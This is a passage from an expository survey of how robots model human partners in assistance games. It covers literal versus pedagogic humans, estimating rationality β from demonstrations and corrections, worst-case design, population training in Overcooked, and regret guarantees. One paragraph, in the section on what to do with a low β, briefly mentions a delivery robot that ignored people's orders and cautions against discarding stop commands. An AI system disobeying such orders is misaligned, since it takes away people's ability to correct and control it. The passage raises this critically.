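| Grass is fine, pedagogic human | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass is off limits, literal human | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Grass is off limits, pedagogic human | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |

The probability that the grass is fine is now 0.2, between the literal robot's 1/3 and the pedagogic robot's 0. The probability that she is literal rises to 0.6, because literal people take the pavement more often overall.

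In the parcel example, where a wrong crossing carries a penalty of $c$, this robot crosses after seeing her on the pavement if $c$ is below 1/4. When half of all people teach, the literal robot stops being the better choice at the same value of $c$. So for any $c$, the robot with the joint belief earns as much as the better of the two simpler robots, if the prior on types is right.

A joint belief also handles repetition correctly. After $n$ walks on the pavement, the probability that the grass is fine is $1/(1+2^{n+1})$, or 1/9 after two. If the robot instead averaged the two types into one person who takes the pavement a quarter of the time when the grass is fine, the probability after two walks would be 1/17. That is too low, because anyone who took the pavement when the grass was fine must be literal and will take it again half the time.

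The method fails if her real type is missing from the list. Suppose she takes the pavement every day out of habit, although the grass is fine. After ten walks the robot puts the chance that the grass is fine at about one in two thousand. It can't detect the error, because she would also take the pavement every time if the grass were off limits. If the robot adds a habitual type and gives the three types equal priors, that probability never falls below 1/4, but this holds even when she really does have to avoid the grass. A longer list of types protects the robot from false certainty but limits what it can learn. If the list includes every possible planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies.

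Two types and the eight reward functions of the coloured grid make only 16 combinations. The robot needs more computation when it also has to predict where people will go. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves among shoppers and holds a belief about each shopper's β and the item she is walking towards. For every time step it looks ahead, the robot has to go through each combination of β, goal and possible movement, and the full calculation repeats this for every place she could have reached by then. Earlier robots that did the full calculation had to move slowly and dealt with two people at most.

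Lu and colleagues instead draw many β–goal pairs from the belief and simulate one walker for each, in parallel on a graphics processor. This is about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor and gives 125 predictions a second. The method still requires a list of goals, which is realistic for a shop but not for the Minecraft houses. Pedagogic types require more computation, since for each of them the robot must also track what the human thinks a literal robot would believe.

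Milli and Dragan's mixed model is the closest thing to a test of joint inference with real teachers, and it didn't make the robot more accurate.

### When no hypothesis fits

A robot can also watch for signs that all its hypotheses are wrong. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat a person's β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains her. If her actions are poor choices according to the model, the estimate of β falls and the robot's predictions spread out.

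Their robot is a small drone that must fly past a walking person without hitting her. It keeps a belief over about ten values of β, updates it with every step she takes, and gives older steps less weight, because a model can fit well at one moment and badly at the next. The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the estimated β with two fixed values, 0.05 (almost no trust in the model) and 10 (almost complete trust).

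When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew, all three versions did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the version with the estimated β kept further away from them than the other two and also reached its own goal sooner. When people headed for a goal that the drone didn't know, the three versions kept similar distances, but the one with the estimated β was several seconds faster.

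The two fixed values are extremes, so a well-chosen constant might have closed some of the gap. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the drone. The safety guarantee is weaker than the 1% limit suggests. The drone rejects any path with more than a 1% chance of collision, but it estimates that chance from only the most dangerous moment on the path. Ten moments with a 1% risk each could add up to a risk of almost 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic and rely on the drone to keep replanning.

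Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to a robot arm, which has to learn what a person wants, whereas the drone only has to avoid people. Their paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extends a 2018 conference paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, which covered only corrections. The arm keeps a joint belief over β and θ, where θ is how much the person cares about efficiency, keeping a cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. Since the Boltzmann formula contains only the product of β and the rewards, the researchers fix the length of θ so that β can be distinguished from the scale of the rewards.

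Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to the table. When they were asked to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right θ with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no θ could represent, β was low for every θ and the robot stayed undecided. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

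A small calculation shows why the method catches some errors and misses others. In the earlier commuter example, the robot thinks that she wants either to save time, which favours the bus, or to ride trains. It considers β values of 0, 1 and 5, with equal priors on these values and on the two goals. Suppose first that she takes the train on five dry days and the bus on five wet ones. Her choices consistently follow the weather, but a robot that ignores the weather gives β = 0 a probability of 77% and stays at even odds on what she wants. The high probability of β = 0, which represents random choice, is a useful warning that the robot's model may be wrong.

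Now suppose she wants to save time but wrongly believes that the train is faster, so she takes it on all ten days. The robot gives β = 5 a probability of 95% and is 99.9% sure that she likes trains. Because she makes the same mistake every day, a wrong θ fits her choices perfectly, and the high β makes the robot more certain of that θ. So although a low β is evidence of a misfit, a high β isn't evidence that the model is right. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to get worse with richer sets of hypotheses, because some hypothesis will nearly always fit, and think only plentiful and varied data can solve it.

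The robot also can't tell from a low β what is wrong. It may be missing something the human cares about, she may not choose the way the Boltzmann model assumes, or she may even be teaching. The teachers on the coloured grid often stepped back onto tiles they had already visited, which would count as wasted time under a literal model. A robot that discounts behaviour its model explains badly might therefore discount some of the most informative demonstrations.

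### What to do with a low β

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification if β is low under every θ, or discard what it can't explain. They tested a version of the second idea with twelve participants, who corrected a moving robot arm by pushing it, for example to lower the cup towards the table or turn it upright. In half of the tasks, the robot had no way to represent what they were correcting. The study compared an ordinary robot, which learned from every push, with one that estimated β and learned less from pushes that fitted badly. An earlier group of participants had supplied examples of pushes that fitted well and pushes that fitted badly.

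When the robot couldn't represent the correction, the version that estimated β came significantly closer to the movement people had been told to teach (p = 0.001). When it could, there was no significant difference. Participants also noticed less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), such as a change in the cup's height after they had corrected its angle. They didn't feel that the robot understood the task better, and its understanding hadn't improved, because it still had no concept of an upright cup.

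When the arm discards a push, it returns to its original path. This does little harm with a cup, but applying the same rule to an order to stop would recreate the problem of the delivery robot that ignored orders for the quiet route. A low β justifies inferring less from an order, but not disobeying it. In the test for missing features by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, a robot that finds its model inadequate keeps obeying.

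### Planning for the worst partner

A designer who can't put probabilities on the types can choose the robot whose lowest payoff across them is highest:

$$\max_R \; \min_k \; U(H_k, R).$$

If the human may be either literal or pedagogic, no robot has a better worst case than the literal robot, under the assumptions of Milli and Dragan's theorem. This follows from the ranking they prove, because no robot does better with a literal human than the literal robot does, and the literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic human as with a literal one. This worst-case argument supports their advice to use the literal robot better than the comparison between the two mismatched teams does.

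Whether the worst case is the right standard is another matter. In the block game with a prior of 0.3 for goal A, the payoffs are:

| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Pedagogic robot | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The worst-case rule picks the literal robot, which avoids a possible loss of 0.1 but gives up a possible gain of 0.6. A designer who instead minimised the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from the best robot for each type, would pick the pedagogic robot. A designer who wanted to protect people with the rarer goal would also pick the pedagogic robot, as noted earlier.

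The rule's choice also depends on which partner types the designer lists. If the list includes a partner who acts at random, and every robot performs worst with that partner, the rule picks the robot that performs best with her. That robot may ignore everything its partner does.

### Training with many partners

In population training, a designer builds many simulated partners and trains the robot to do well with all of them. If the goal is a high average score, this is equivalent to giving the robot a joint belief. For example, if one partner in ten teaches, the robot learns to act as if it had a 10% prior on teachers. The robot never has to list the types, which makes the method practical for large games, but training can only prepare the robot for behaviour that resembles that of some partner in the population.

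Most of the evidence comes from the cooking game Overcooked. *PopGen* (2026) tested robots with partners that specialized in certain tasks. One simulated partner put onions in the pots but never cooked or served them. With this partner, a robot trained by self-play picked up a dish about 22 times a game but served no soup, because it never started the pot cooking. With partners who only served, it did almost nothing and never added an onion. Robots trained by two earlier population methods also kept to plating, perhaps because their practice partners differed in skill or style but not in role.

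The robot in *PopGen* divided the work better. It added about five onions a game with partners who only served, and almost none with partners who filled the pots themselves. But with the partner who only added onions, it still served fewer than one soup a game on average.

The robot can also try to identify its partner's strategy and adapt to it. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a robot that did this was paired with twelve simulated partners it had never met and scored highest in most kitchens. The exception was a kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone. There, a plain best response to the population did better. Identifying a partner's type may help little when the layout determines what each cook must do.

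Tests with people are fewer and harder to compare. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played one-minute games with robots. The robot that had practised with a variety of suboptimal partners scored higher than the others (p < 0.001) and got in people's way less often. Scores with people were still generally lower than scores between programs, which the paper attributes to differences in people's experience with the game. A minute also leaves little time for either side to adapt, which is why *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses four-minute games.

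*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens during training. The resulting robot beat earlier methods when paired with clones of human players in the five standard kitchens. The paper also tested it with people in two of those kitchens.

These results are good evidence that varied practice helps a robot work with strangers who share a known goal, which in these kitchens is making soup. They are weaker evidence about assistance games, where the robot has to learn what the person wants. A robot that adjusts to a partner's habits may still be unable to tell a habit from a preference.

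### Learning from results alone

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues replace the human model with repeated play. Their game, published in July 2026, has $T$ rounds, each with its own θ. In each round, the human acts first and the assistant responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, and the assistant sees its size. In the usual assistance game, by contrast, the robot never observes the reward and has to infer it from the human's actions.

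They measure success by assistance regret, which compares the reward earned with a share α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H, \pi^R;\, \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward earned in round $t$, and the guaranteed share is the 63% mentioned earlier. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

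For each human action, the assistant records how well its different responses turn out and favours those that have done well recently. In the earlier example of the red and blue buttons, it would try tea and coffee after each button and soon learn which drink earns a reward after red. This breaks the symmetry that the recursion from literal to pedagogic players could not break, because the assistant can tell from the rewards which code the human is using.

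The human has to run the demanding optimisation described earlier, which produces a plan with policies for both players, and follow her half of it. The assistant has to learn its half from the rewards, so the plan mustn't change too often. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair's regret is at most the regret of the plan plus a term that depends on how often the plan changes and how quickly the assistant learns its half.

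With suitable algorithms, regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, or as $\sqrt{T}$ if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human spell out a new policy for the assistant. Both bounds also contain large factors. With five actions for each player, and taking the unstated constant to be 1, the first bound guarantees nothing until about two trillion rounds, and the second until a few hundred million. The algorithms may do much better than their bounds, but the theorem alone doesn't show that they are practical for a household robot.

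The assistant's half of the result is useful even if the human follows no such algorithm. Its score sheets guarantee that, over a long enough time, it does nearly as well as the best fixed way of responding to the actions she took, and this requires no human model. But the comparison takes her actions as given. If she presses the buttons at random, every response looks equally good and the assistant learns nothing, while a robot that had encouraged her to signal might have done far better.

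θ may change in every round, but the whole sequence has to be fixed before play starts. If her preferences can depend on what the players did earlier, a guarantee against exact regret (α = 1) becomes impossible. Suppose she can want any of three drinks and has only two buttons, and the reward is 1 for the right drink. In hindsight, some drink came up in at most a third of the rounds, so a code for the other two would have earned at least 2/3 per round.

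The players can't match this if an adversary picks each drink after studying their past play. To get a drink right more than half the time, they need a button after which the assistant serves that drink more than half the time. No button can do this for two drinks, so with two buttons, the players get at least one of the three drinks right at most half the time. If the adversary picks that drink each round, they earn at most 1/2 per round and fall short by at least 1/6, however long they play. With $N$ drinks and $N-1$ buttons, the shortfall is at least $(N-2)/(2N)$ per round.

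This argument doesn't contradict the 63% guarantee for three or four drinks, because 63% of 2/3 or of 3/4 is less than 1/2. With five drinks and four buttons it does, because 63% of 4/5 is slightly more than 1/2. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible case, but it doesn't show that learning fails with ordinary people. Their preferences can respond to what a robot does, as when someone tires of tea because the robot keeps making it, but they don't choose their tastes to defeat the robot.

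### Making her choices easier to interpret

Taking the pavement was ambiguous because a literal human had no reason to prefer either route. A robot can give her one by standing on the pavement, so that walking around it reduces her reward by, say, 0.1. If the grass is fine, a rational human will now cross it, whether she is literal or pedagogic. If she still takes the pavement, the robot can infer that the grass is off limits without knowing her type.

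She loses the 0.1 only when the grass is off limits, so her average loss is 0.05. In the parcel example with $c = 1/4$, a robot with the joint belief earns 3/8 per delivery, and one that knows whether the grass is fine earns 1/2. The gain of 1/8 on the first parcel therefore exceeds the average loss from the detour. This works only if she responds to small differences in reward. With a β of 1, she would still take the pavement about 48% of the time when the grass was fine, and she would need a β of about 30 to cross the grass 95% of the time.

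Kleine Büning and colleagues develop this into a general method. Their robot announces its policy at the start of each episode, and the human responds to it. In one example, the human is heading for an unknown place in a maze and the robot decides which doors to unlock. Different open doors lead her to take different paths, which together reveal where she wants to go. If she always responds optimally and some mild further conditions hold, the robot's average loss per episode goes to zero. In simulated mazes and random decision problems, the robot estimated the reward much better than ordinary IRL did. The method assumes that the human understands the robot's whole policy before she acts, which is easier when the policy is a choice of doors to unlock than it would be for most robots.

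The robot can also remove the ambiguity by asking a question. After seeing her on the pavement, with $c = 1/4$, the robot with the joint belief gains 0.2 on average from a truthful answer about the grass, so it should ask if doing so reduces her reward by less than that. The literal robot expects to gain about 0.17, and the pedagogic robot expects to gain nothing because it is already certain. Doubt about her type therefore gives a robot an extra reason to ask. But the robot also needs a human model to interpret her answer, since she may misunderstand the question, and the experiments on clarifying questions described earlier used a language model in place of a person.

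A robot can also show its partner what it has inferred. Otherwise, a pedagogic human has to imagine what the robot believes, and the real teachers on the coloured grid may have imagined quite different observers. If she can see the robot's belief, she can correct any mistakes and stop once it has understood. The arm used by Bobu and colleagues provides a basic form of this feedback by changing course shortly after a push, so she can feel that it has responded and let go. Their study doesn't show how much the visible response helped, because it compared two ways of learning from pushes and the arm moved visibly in both. They list better ways of conveying what the robot has learned as future work.

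Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, perhaps by making them simpler. The kitchen simulations support this suggestion, because the human's teaching mattered far more in them than the robot's model. On the coloured grid, instructions and a bonus were enough to get people to teach. No one has tested whether a simpler robot would also make people better teachers.
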